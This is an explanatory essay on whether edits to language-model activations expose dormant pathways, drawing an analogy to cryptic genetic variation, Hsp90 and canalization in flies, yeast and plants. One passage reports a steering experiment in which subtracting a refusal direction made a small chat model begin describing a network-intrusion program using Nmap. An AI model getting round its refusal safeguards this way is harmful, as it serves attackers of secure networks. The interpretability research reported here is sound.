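# Whether interventions on neural network internals reveal latent pathways that normal inputs never use

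## What it means for a network to have a pathway that inputs never use

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside neural networks, including language models. Its main experiment is the intervention, in which a researcher changes some of the numbers a network computes while processing a text, keeps the text and the network's learned parameters (its weights) the same, and observes the output. If the output changes as predicted, the researcher usually concludes that the network uses those numbers to do the task. That conclusion can be wrong, because the edit may have triggered a computation that no ordinary text triggers.

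*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports a possible example in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights. The model had to make verbs agree with their subjects, continuing "The key near the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys near the cabinet" with "are". Liu and Chen trained an edit to the model's internal state that would switch the verb. They prevented the edit from changing the part of the state that an unrestricted search had picked, and also the part that varies most between sentences. With these restrictions, the edit made the model prefer the intended verb in only about 6% of examples.

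Two explanations fit those successes. Information about number may extend beyond the excluded parts, so the edit still reached the model's ordinary agreement mechanism. Or the edit may have pushed later parts of the network to values they do not take on real sentences, producing the right verb by another route. To look for that other route, Liu and Chen reran the successful cases while keeping later units within the range they show on unedited sentences with the same answer. In 49 of 154 successes, the preference for the chosen verb then shrank by more than the model's typical margin between the two verbs. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates, because the true mechanism in Qwen is unknown and restricting the units can itself disturb the network. In Pythia-6.9B, a model of similar size, a comparable test on three tasks found no such case among 2,232 successes.

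A natural-use mechanism is a computation that produces the behaviour on unedited inputs. A dormant pathway, by contrast, is a route through the network that stays inactive on a stated set of unedited inputs but can affect the output once an intervention activates it.

### Inside a transformer

Qwen and Pythia are transformers, like most current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B).

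Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so what the model computed at "keys" can reach "cabinet", the position from which it predicts the verb. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and consists of many units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and, in the simplest design, outputs zero unless the sum passes a threshold.

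Neither part overwrites the list it receives. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field, each part adds its output to what is already there. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the rule for layer ℓ is

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) stands for the lists as they leave the layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next one.

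An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B as its running example, where each activation is a vector of 896 numbers, or a point in 896-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted mixture of the numbers, and several directions together span a subspace. Grammatical number might correspond to a direction along which sentences with plural subjects score high and sentences with singular subjects score low.

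A model's natural distribution for a specified set of unedited inputs is the distribution of activations it produces on them. Researchers call an edited activation's departure from this distribution "divergence".

### Four ways to intervene

The two cabinet sentences are enough to illustrate the interventions researchers use most. Here, the singular sentence is the base and the plural one is the source.

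In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on the source sentence, stores an activation, and then runs the base sentence with the stored activation in place of its own. If the model now continues "The key near the cabinet" with "are", the copied activation carried information about the plural that later layers can use. Whole-state patching copies the entire activation and involves no training, so it transfers only what the network itself computed.

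In *ablation*, a researcher sets a component's output to zero or to an average, or erases one kind of information from it, and checks whether the model still picks the right verb. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an ablation experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which researchers erased information about grammatical number at different layers and measured how agreement accuracy changed.

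*Steering* adds the same vector to the activations for every sentence, at a strength the researcher chooses. The vector is usually the average activation on one group of prompts minus the average on another (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*). Here it would be the average for prompts with plural subjects minus the average for those with singular ones, and adding it should push the model towards "are".

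*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, learns which part of the activation to patch. In its simplest form it trains one direction *a*, of length one, and replaces the base activation with

h(base) + (a·h(source) − a·h(base)) a

so that the value along *a* comes from the plural sentence and everything at right angles to it stays as it was. Training adjusts *a* until the patched model favours "are", while the model's own weights stay fixed.

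Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, trained DAS on almost exactly this sentence, with "The man" and "The men" as subjects. They tested each learned direction on 100 new pairs and, as a control, checked whether it also affected the choice between unrelated words such as "dog" and "run". This control can detect an edit that changes the output indiscriminately, but it can't show whether an edit specific to verbs uses the model's usual pathway. DAS training doesn't favor that pathway either, because it rewards any direction that produces the intended verb.

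Researchers score these experiments in two main ways. The logit difference is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 2 means "are" is about seven times as probable as "is". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of sentence pairs on which the edited model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. It counts only whether the answer flipped, regardless of how much more probable "are" is than "is".

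A high score on either measure is little evidence of which pathway the intervention used. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, a model completes a film review with "great" or "terrible". Intervening on a single DAS direction just before the output changed the logit difference three times as much as replacing the whole input did. Changing the review alone never produces an effect that large.

### Three senses of "never used"

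Whether a pathway counts as unused depends on which inputs are considered. The easiest claim to check is that it stays inactive on a test set. Liu and Chen built artificial neurons to meet this standard. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and its threshold is set slightly above the highest sum that any prompt in their benchmark produces, so it outputs exactly zero on all of those prompts. But the agreement prompts all come from one template, filled with 47 noun pairs and eight prepositions, and other text, such as a recipe or a line of computer code, could still produce a sum above the threshold.

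Some authors use "dormant" for an even weaker condition. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls a direction dormant when its value is nearly the same on the two prompts being compared, even if that value is not zero.

A stronger claim is that the pathway stays inactive on everything the model's training data could contain. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this sense with its "hidden pathway", which is inactive on the whole natural support for a given context, meaning every internal state that the data distribution can produce there. Nobody can inspect all of those states, so in practice the evidence comes from a sample. If a neuron stays at zero on 10,000 passages drawn at random from the training data, we can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer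 than about 3 in 10,000 passages. In a corpus of a billion passages, it could still fire on up to about 300,000.

The strongest claim is that no prompt can activate the pathway, not even gibberish that nobody has ever typed. A theorem by Mishra and colleagues seems at first to prove this. Prompts are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. If a steering vector shifts one of those points, the probability that it lands exactly on another is zero. A steered state is therefore almost surely unreachable, meaning that no actual prompt produces it. The proof assumes smooth neurons, ordinary random starting weights and exact arithmetic, and it covers the common steering method as well as random vectors.

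The theorem covers only exact matches, though, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a natural state can come to a steered one. This matters for pathways because a neuron with a threshold fires for every activation on one side of a boundary, and a steered state that no prompt reproduces may be on the same side as thousands of states that prompts do produce. To show that a pathway is out of reach, one would have to show that no prompt produces a state in the region where it fires. Checking every prompt individually is impractical because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length.

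Each of these claims implies the weaker ones, provided the test set is the kind of text the model trained on. A pathway that no prompt can activate is inactive on all the training data, and a pathway that is inactive on all the training data is inactive on any sample from it. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. One of Liu and Chen's neurons may fire on a song lyric, and a neuron that no training text activates may still respond to a jumble of rare symbols.

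"Silent" can also be too narrow a word. The Qwen candidates all involved neurons that are active on ordinary sentences, and the edit drove those neurons beyond their usual range. None of the candidates depended on neurons that are normally off, so the unused part is a level of activity rather than a set of neurons.

### What an edit can be evidence for

Suppose an edit reliably turns "is" into "are". The most modest conclusion is that the edit is sufficient to change the output on inputs like these, which the experiment tests directly. This conclusion holds even if the edit works through a dormant pathway. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes what patching finds as a control handle, and other handles may work equally well. Someone who only wants a model to be more polite can accept an unnatural route, as long as it keeps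 working on new prompts.

A model naturally uses a mechanism if it produces the behaviour through that mechanism when nobody intervenes. A successful edit supports a claim of natural use only on the assumption that the edit did not activate a parallel pathway. Lin and Liu (2026) call this assumption pathway exclusivity in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats the natural pathway as a separate check. If that check fails, the claim about a direction should be weakened, even if the direction has a plausible label and editing it has the right effect on the output.

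Researchers often leave the assumption unstated. Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six mentioned some of those assumptions in passing. One person coded the papers, which were chosen for the purpose, so the count illustrates the habit but doesn't measure how common it is. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had established. They attributed much of this to loose vocabulary, including verbs such as "encodes" that are used in more than one sense.

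The remaining claim is that the model has this ability in some form, whether or not it ever shows it without intervention. Evaluating this claim requires working out how much of the result came from the edit itself. For example, a researcher could add the direction used to compute the model's score for "are" just before the output. This would raise the score after any sentence, so the increase would not be evidence of grammatical ability.

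Mishra and colleagues ran a steering experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model. The model refused a request for a program to break into a secure network. When they subtracted a direction associated with refusal, it began to describe a program using Nmap, a network-scanning tool. The direction came from a general contrast between prompts and had nothing to do with Nmap, so the specifics must have come from the model's weights and the request. The result supports the claims that this edit can control whether the model refuses and that the model can at least begin such an answer. It does not show that a clever prompt that overcame the refusal would produce the same internal state.

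The Qwen edit is weak evidence of control, since it usually failed. The model clearly has the capacity to choose between "is" and "are", because it does so correctly in many unedited sentences. The edit leaves open whether the model uses the pathway on normal inputs, which is the claim researchers most often run such experiments to test. Grant and colleagues judge whether a divergence is harmless or pernicious according to the claim being tested, and Liu and Chen allow that activity outside the natural range may be acceptable when the claim is only about control.

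Which sense of "never used" matters also depends on the claim being tested. Showing that a pathway is inactive on a given set of sentences is enough to reject the claim that the model relies on it for those sentences. Much more evidence is needed to rule out that a user could ever activate it. A behaviour that has been shown only under an intervention, and never on an unedited input, is a perturbation-only capacity. This label describes the current evidence and leaves open whether some prompt would produce the behaviour. Biologists face a similar uncertainty with cryptic variation, which consists of inherited differences that stay invisible until something disturbs an organism's normal development.

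## What perturbation experiments in biology showed about hidden variation

Wild fruit flies differ in their genes and grow up at different temperatures, yet almost all of them have the same pattern of wing veins. In 1942 the British biologist Conrad Waddington proposed the term canalization for the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite genetic or environmental disturbance. He compared a developing embryo to a ball rolling down a valley. The valley's sides return the ball to its course after a small push, but a hard enough push sends it over the ridge into another valley.

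### Heat shock and fly wings

In an experiment published in 1953, Waddington exposed developing flies to a burst of heat, and about 40% of them grew wings with a cross-vein missing. He bred from those flies, heated their offspring, and again selected the ones without the vein, repeating this for several generations. Eventually some flies lacked the vein even without a heat shock. In a similar experiment he used ether vapour, which made some flies develop a second thorax, the middle section of the body. After about 20 generations of selection, some flies developed it without the ether.

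Most geneticists explain the result with a threshold. Suppose a fly lacks the vein if it carries at least ten gene variants that weaken vein growth, and heat lowers that number to six. If the flies in the original population carry between two and eight such variants, they all have the vein at normal temperatures, but heat removes it from those with six or more. Breeding from those flies concentrates the variants until some descendants carry ten and lack the vein even without heat. Waddington accepted this account as a simplified version of his own.

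On this explanation, the variants were already in the population. Hermisson and Wagner, in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, cite a supporting control in which selection after a similar treatment had no effect in inbred lines, whose members are nearly identical genetically. But heat can also create the variants it seems to reveal. Fanti and colleagues repeated Waddington's experiment in 2017 with DNA sequencing, and traced the altered wings to small deletions and to mobile pieces of DNA that the heat had set moving.

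### Hsp90 as a buffer

In 1998 Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist proposed that the protein Hsp90 could do the buffering. Hsp90 is a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins fold into their working shapes. Many of those proteins control development. When they weakened Hsp90 in fruit flies with mutations and with drugs, deformities appeared in nearly every part of the adult body, including eyes, wings and legs. Which deformity appeared depended on the strain of fly.

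They then bred from the deformed flies, as Waddington had. One line with deformed eyes began with a single affected male and three or four normal-looking females. Selection made the deformities common, and they soon appeared in flies whose Hsp90 worked normally. The variants that caused them were therefore heritable, and once enough were combined, they could produce deformities without a weakened Hsp90.

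Rutherford and Lindquist concluded that Hsp90 normally suppresses the effects of many genetic variants, which can then accumulate unseen. Biologists call a gene that lets cryptic variation build up in this way a capacitor. Stress that overloads Hsp90 would expose the variants' effects, and selection could then act on them. This loss of buffering, which makes disturbances have larger effects than before, is called decanalization. *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* (Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich, 2016) describes how experiments on the plant *Arabidopsis* and on yeast extended the finding. In some yeast experiments, however, weakening Hsp90 reduced the differences between strains.

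### Why variation can appear without a lost buffer

The appearance of hidden variation does not prove that a buffer failed, because it may also depend on how selection had shaped the population before anyone disturbed it. Hermisson and Wagner make this argument in their chapter and develop it mathematically in a 2004 paper.

Take 100 possible mutations that might affect a fly's wing. Suppose 50 of them alter the wing in normal conditions and 50 do nothing. Suppose also that 50 alter it after a heat shock, but not the same 50. Heat changes which mutations matter and leaves their number alone. If the two sets are independent, the mutations divide like this:

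| | Alters the wing after heat | No effect after heat |
|---|---|---|
| Alters the wing normally | 25 | 25 |
| No effect normally | 25 | 25 |

Flies with misshapen wings leave fewer offspring, so over many generations selection removes the 50 mutations in the upper row. The 50 in the lower row have no effect that selection could act on, so they can spread by chance. By the time a researcher collects the flies, they all look alike in normal conditions.

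The researcher now applies heat. Of the 50 variants still in the population, 25 alter the wing, and flies that looked identical become visibly different. They had looked identical because selection had already removed every variant that alters the wing at normal temperatures. Heat did not break a protective buffer, since a new mutation, drawn at random from all 100 variants, has the same 50% chance of altering the wing with heat as without it.

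In this example, heat would expose hidden variation even if it made development sturdier. If only 30 of the 100 mutations matter after heat, 15 in each row, selection in normal conditions still leaves the lower row. Heat then exposes 15 previously hidden variants, even though a new mutation is less likely to have an effect than it was before. Richardson, Uppendahl and colleagues make the same point in *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness* (2013), using two versions of a gene that each hide the effects of a different set of mutations. Although the two versions can't both be the better buffer, a population that has evolved with either one will show hidden variation when a researcher swaps in the other.

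The argument holds only if conditions change which variants matter, rather than turning all effects up or down together. Geneticists call it epistasis when one gene's effect depends on another. An older model by the geneticist James Rendel did not allow for this, because it assumed that all the genes behind a trait feed into one underlying quantity, which a curve then converts into the visible trait. Where the curve is flat, genetic differences barely show. A mutation that moves the population to a steeper part of the curve makes every difference more visible, including differences due to new mutations. With a single underlying quantity, released variation does imply a lost buffer. Hermisson and Wagner observe that with two or more quantities, the slope can rise in one dimension and fall in another, so released variation no longer implies a lost buffer. They found variable epistasis in all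 the classic cases where researchers had suspected canalization.

There is also direct evidence that conditions change which variants have an effect. In *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, Paaby and Gibson (2016) use the term conditional neutrality for a variant that has an effect in one environment and none in another. They cite measurements in nematode worms of variants that alter gene activity. Of the 308 variants that acted on distant genes, 59% had temperature-specific effects, compared with 8% of the 188 that acted on a nearby gene.

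If Hermisson and Wagner are right that past selection towards a single best form creates the illusion of a buffer, the illusion should also vanish in flies that selection has not pushed towards the same form. They cite a 1997 study of halteres, the small balancing organs behind a fly's wings. The fly lines in that study came from different populations and had drifted apart or adapted to different optima. A mutation that disrupts the halteres did not increase the differences between the lines.

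### Tests with new mutations

Testing whether a gene buffers mutations requires measuring mutations that selection has not yet filtered. Researchers can do this in yeast with a mutation accumulation experiment. They start many lines from one ancestor and, about every 20 generations, restart each line from a randomly picked colony that grew from a single cell. Harmful mutations then survive almost as easily as harmless ones, because a slow-growing colony is as likely to be picked as a fast-growing one. Two studies used lines that had gone through about 2,062 generations of this procedure.

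Richardson and colleagues studied HTZ1, a gene for one of the proteins that DNA winds around. They deleted HTZ1 in a copy of each of 79 lines, so that the two versions of each line differed only in whether they had the gene. They then photographed the cells under a microscope and reduced 187 measurements of cell shape to 33 independent components.

Without HTZ1, genetically identical cells varied more in all 33 components, and clearly so in 30. HTZ1 therefore buffers cells against small random differences in their surroundings and internal chemistry. Removing HTZ1 clearly changed the variance between lines, which comes from mutations, in only nine components, raising it in four and lowering it in five. If HTZ1 protected cells from mutations, the lines without it should have been consistently more diverse.

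HTZ1 still interacted with the mutations. Deleting it affected the cells of different lines differently, but mostly by changing how the lines ranked. For example, a line with unusually large cells might become average while another line's cells became unusually large. In the typical component, these changes in rank accounted for 99.9% of the interaction, and a general increase in the differences between lines accounted for almost none of it.

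In *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90*, Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016) tested whether the protein Hsp90 hides the effects of mutations. They blocked it with a low dose of the drug geldanamycin in 94 mutation accumulation lines and measured 29 components of cell shape. If Hsp90 hid the effects of mutations, blocking it should have made the lines more different from one another. Instead, the lines became clearly more alike in seven components and clearly more different in none. Working Hsp90 was, if anything, enhancing the effects of new mutations, which biologists call potentiation.

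Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues then repeated the experiment on four collections of yeast that had been through selection: 36 strains used to brew ale, 24 from habitats around the world, 18 of a related species from English soil, and 18 derived from the soil strains. Blocking Hsp90 tended to increase the differences in all four, as in the older studies. The same drug at the same dose gave opposite results depending on whether selection had already removed the variants whose effects are visible when Hsp90 is working.

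The mutation accumulation lines all came from one ancestor, which might have responded oddly to the drug. To check, the researchers crossed two distantly related strains and tested 78 of the offspring. Each offspring carried old variants in combinations that selection had never filtered, and the drug again tended to reduce the differences among them. A chemically unrelated Hsp90 blocker changed the mutation accumulation lines in nearly the same way (typical correlation 0.95). Shortening the cells' growth period gave a weaker match (0.76), so slower growth is unlikely to explain the result.

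Both studies concern the shape of yeast cells, and Hsp90 might behave differently in a developing animal. They also don't count against the existence of cryptic variation, which was plentiful in the wild strains. But they weaken the inference that a buffer must have failed whenever a perturbation releases variation. Schell and colleagues suggest replacing "buffer" and "capacitor" with "global modifier", a gene that changes the effects of many variants, whether it strengthens or weakens them. The older idea remains a hypothesis, and *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues, 2024) reviews the case for buffer genes, with Hsp90 as a main example.

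### Two recent cases with known genes

The early fly experiments showed that hidden variants existed but did not identify them. Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025), in *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, traced one to its gene in the red flour beetle. They injected male pupae with RNA that blocks the production of HSP90 (the same protein; the spelling varies) and mated them with untreated females. Many of the offspring had malformed legs, but this defect was not heritable, so it was damage from the treatment, not hidden variation. When the researchers bred from the malformed beetles, 32 of 757 grandchildren had unusually small eyes, a trait not seen before in that stock. All 32 came from two of the 15 families. A drug that blocks HSP90 produced the same small eyes in 39 of 764 offspring at the higher dose, and did so again in two repeats.

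The small-eye trait persisted for generations without further treatment. Genome sequencing pointed to a region containing *atonal*, a gene involved in eye development, and blocking *atonal* in normal larvae also produced small eyes. In constant light, small-eyed pairs had an average of 24.3 offspring, against 18.3 for normal-eyed pairs from the same families. Under a normal day-night cycle, the averages were 21.0 and 20.4, too close to tell apart.

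This is good evidence that a hidden variant can be specific, heritable and even useful, but weaker evidence about why it had stayed hidden. The small eyes appear when a beetle inherits the variant from both parents, and in later crosses between carriers, about a fifth to a quarter of the offspring had them even though HSP90 was working normally. The trait may have gone unseen partly because the variant was rare and carriers seldom mated with each other. Still, the trait appeared repeatedly after different treatments, which suggests that HSP90 plays a part, and blocking HSP90 also lowered the activity of *atonal*. Sayed and colleagues did not test new mutations, so the experiment does not show whether HSP90 protects beetles from mutations in general.

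A tomato experiment gives stronger evidence for a buffer. Zebell, Martí-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptic variation fuels plant phenotypic change through hierarchical epistasis*, studied two closely related genes, *J2* and *EJ2*, that keep a tomato plant's flower clusters from branching. They made seven different edits to the DNA that controls *EJ2*. None of the seven caused branching in plants with a working *J2*, but all of them did, to varying degrees, in plants with a broken *J2*. Three smaller edits, each changing a single DNA letter, had no effect on branching even when *J2* was broken.

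Selection can't account for this result, because the researchers made the edits themselves in otherwise similar plants. *J2* covers for a weakened *EJ2*, much as some later components of a language model make up for the removal of an earlier one. But this buffering is narrow, since it involves one gene covering for a close relative. Zebell and colleagues then added a second pair of genes and counted branches in more than 35,000 flower clusters from 216 genetic combinations. Mutations within a pair reinforced each other, but the more one pair was disrupted, the less mutations in the other pair mattered. The size of a variant's hidden effect therefore depended on the plant's other mutations, and a single perturbation could not establish it.

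### Stored and unshaped behaviour in networks

Training a neural network resembles selection in one respect. It adjusts the weights according to the outputs on the training inputs, but does not directly constrain what the network would do in internal states that those inputs never produce. An intervention can put the network into such a state, as a heat shock puts a fly into conditions that selection rarely acted on. Because this is an analogy, the yeast results are not evidence about language models, but they show which inferences need more support.

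A very small network makes the problem concrete. Let its output be

y = 2x₁ + w·x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are two internal values and w is a weight. Suppose x₂ is zero on every training input. The output is then 2x₁ whatever w is. Training changes a weight in proportion to its influence on the error, and here w has no influence, so it keeps its random starting value. (Many training methods also shrink all weights a little at each step, which would pull w towards zero.) If a researcher now sets x₂ to 3, the output changes by 3w. With w = 0.5 it rises by 1.5, and with w = −1 it falls by 3. The change is real and repeatable, but training never chose it.

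Behaviour of this kind is unshaped, meaning that it appears in a state training never acted on, as a by-product of weights that training set for other purposes or not at all. Behaviour is stored if training built a computation that produces it and something in the network now keeps that computation switched off on normal inputs. The effect of the edit can look the same in both cases, but describing an edit as having "unlocked" an ability implies that the ability was stored.

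The difficulty of what an edit produces gives some indication of whether training shaped the weights involved. To switch a model from "is" to "are", an edit only has to change the difference between two scores. Even an arbitrary weight that training never shaped will move that difference one way or the other, so a researcher who can choose the sign and strength of the edit can often cause the switch. Such weights are much less likely to produce a long, correct and specific answer. The small Llama model's description of a network-scanning program is the beginning of such an answer, though even there the edit might have created an unusual route from what the model had learned to the output.

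The training history is better evidence, when researchers know it. In *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"* (2014), Watson, Wagner and colleagues simulated gene networks under selection that alternated between several target forms. The networks evolved the ability to develop into any of the earlier targets, much as some simple neural networks recall stored patterns from a partial cue. If a disturbance makes such a network produce an old target, researchers can say it exposed something stored because they know which forms selection had rewarded.

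If an edit to one component makes a chat model produce outputs it normally never produces, the component may have been a safeguard that suppressed them. Alternatively, the edit may have made the output depend on parts of the network that training never corrected because they didn't matter before. A researcher could apply many random disturbances, as in the yeast studies, chosen without regard to the model's normal behaviour, with the component intact and with it disabled. If the component is a general buffer, the outputs should vary more without it. If they vary equally but in response to different disturbances, the component more closely resembles HTZ1. A component that suppresses one particular behaviour would need a narrower test, like the one for *J2*.

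The heat in Fanti's fly experiments caused some of the mutations. Similarly, a direction that researchers train until it produces the desired word may itself create part of the result.

Waddington's experiments also combined two kinds of change that are separate in a network. The heat shock disturbed the development of one fly, while the breeding changed the genes of its descendants. *Deep CANALs* (Juliani, Safron and Kanai, 2024) uses deep learning to refine a theory of mental illness based on canalization. It makes a similar distinction between the landscape that activity moves through during inference and the one that learning moves through as it changes the weights. An activation edit changes only the activity. The closest counterpart to Waddington's selection would be to train a model further on the behaviour that an edit exposed. If this worked, it would show that the model can learn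 the behaviour, but not that it had used the pathway before.

### Models that agree until something disturbs them

The analogy fails for a single network because cryptic variation is a difference between individuals. The yeast studies compared the variation among many lines to test whether a gene buffers mutations. An edit that makes one model produce a new output is like a single deformed fly with no population to compare it to. The closest counterpart to cryptic variation is a set of models that behave alike on normal inputs but differ under stress.

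*Wild worm embryogenesis harbors ubiquitous polygenic modifier variation* (Paaby, White and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment on 55 wild strains of the nematode *C. elegans* from around the world. In ordinary conditions, few embryos of any strain die. The researchers reduced the activity of 29 genes that embryos need, one at a time in every strain, and counted the dead embryos. For each gene, the strains differed in how many embryos survived.

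About half of the inherited differences did not depend on which gene was silenced. Some strains were more sensitive to the method of silencing genes, so the same treatment perturbed them more strongly. The other half depended on the combination of strain and gene. In that half, a strain's response to losing one gene did little to predict its response to losing another, even when the two genes work together.

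*BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020) reports a similar pattern in language models. The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies began from the same pretrained weights and saw the same data, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second.

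D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) name the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the usual kind. They found such sets of models in image recognition, medical prediction and language processing, and models within a set performed differently on tests designed to probe them. The training data did not determine how the BERT copies handled swapped subjects and objects, so a high score on those sentences is partly luck. Training could also leave a model's response to an edit undetermined. If the response appears in one copy and not in others that agree on all normal inputs, training did not require it.

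These studies changed inputs rather than activations, and extending them to activations is not straightforward. Separately trained networks can arrange their internal values differently, so a direction that tracks grammatical number in one network may track something else, or nothing, in another. A researcher would have to find the corresponding direction in each network before comparing the effects. The worm experiments suggest that the strength of the edit also matters. An edit of a fixed size disturbs a network more if its activations normally vary little, so some of the differences between networks would reflect how strongly each was disturbed.

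## How an edit can switch on a silent unit

In the small network y = 2x₁ + w·x₂, the researcher set the idle value x₂ by hand. Common editing methods can do the same by accident. In a paper on divergence presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Grant and colleagues prove that patching part of an activation sometimes produces a state outside the natural distribution. They also construct a small network in which such a state changes the answer through a unit that no natural input activates.

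### Mixing two natural states

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the natural activations for some class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. One natural activation is at the right-hand edge of the disc, at c + (r, 0), and another is at the top, at c + (0, r). If a researcher patches the first number of the right-hand point into the top point, the result is c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

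√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

which puts it outside the disc, although both of its numbers came from natural activations. In the same way, one real person's height combined with another's weight can describe a body that nobody has.

In this example, if both points are drawn uniformly from the disc, only about 9% of patches land outside it. Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that patches are guaranteed to stay inside a region only if every combination of individually natural values is itself natural. Any convex region (one without dents or holes) other than a box with sides parallel to the axes contains at least one pair of points whose patch falls outside.

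Whole-state patching avoids the problem at the site of the edit, because the result is the source activation itself. The rest of the run still uses values from the base text, though, so the combination may be new. The theorem also does not establish how far out a patch will land, or whether the later layers will respond to the difference.

### When divergence is harmless

Some changes to an activation have no effect on later layers. In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues use the example of a layer that computes x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁ − 2x₂. Adding either 1 or 1,000 to both inputs leaves both results the same, however far the activation moves from its natural values. The changes that a layer's weights turn into zero form the layer's null-space.

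The behavioural null-space extends this idea to the rest of the network. If f stands for all the computation from a given layer to the output, the behavioural null-space at an activation h is the set of changes v for which

f(h + v) = f(h)

Divergence can also be harmless outside the null-space. Suppose later layers use only the signs of two numbers that normally rise and fall together, so that (1, 1) and (3, 3) are natural activations. Patching can produce (3, 1), which is unnatural but has the same signs and leads to the same answer.

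Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, or when it causes a change that affects the output only in some other context. The harm depends on the claim being made, so their slides distinguish finding "a" pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway that does it. An edit that activates a dormant pathway can support only the first claim.

A change in the behavioural null-space, which leaves the output the same, can still mislead, depending on the claim. For example, an edit might raise one unit and lower another so that their effects cancel at the output. This doesn't matter if the claim concerns only the output, but it is misleading if the claim is about what those two units normally do.

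### A network with four inputs and three units

Grant and colleagues' main example has an activation of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed into three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The network adds up the three units and outputs "class A" if the total is above zero and "class B" otherwise. Class A has only two natural activations, A1 and A2, and class B has only two, B1 and B2.

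The edit is a mean-difference vector, the kind most often used for steering. The class-A activations average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the class-B activations average (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which the researcher adds to each class-B activation to turn it into class A.

| State | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
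| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1 edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B2 edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The edit works on both activations, but in different ways. B1 becomes class A entirely through unit 3, which fires only when h₁ + h₂ is greater than h₃ + h₄. None of the four natural activations meets that condition, so the unit is silent on all of them. The edit makes B1 meet it partly by pushing h₄ below zero. The vector subtracts 0.5 from h₄ because class-B activations have 0.5 there on average, but B1 has 0, so it ends up with −0.5, a value that never occurs naturally.

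B2, by contrast, becomes class A through unit 1, which the natural input A1 also activates. The edited activation is still unnatural, but the three units output 0.25, 0 and 0, as they do for A1, so any later layers would receive the same numbers as on a natural class-A input. Grant and colleagues attribute the flip in general to the hidden pathway, but their figures support this only for B1. A researcher who only counted correct answers would record two successes and could not tell that one came from a silent unit.

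Which units switch on also depends on the strength of the edit. If the researcher multiplies the vector by a factor t before adding it to B1, unit 3 switches on when t passes 2/3, and unit 2 also switches on when t passes 1. For B2, unit 1 switches on at any positive t, and unit 3 also switches on above t = 4/3. An edit that activates only a natural unit at one strength can therefore also activate a silent unit at a higher strength.

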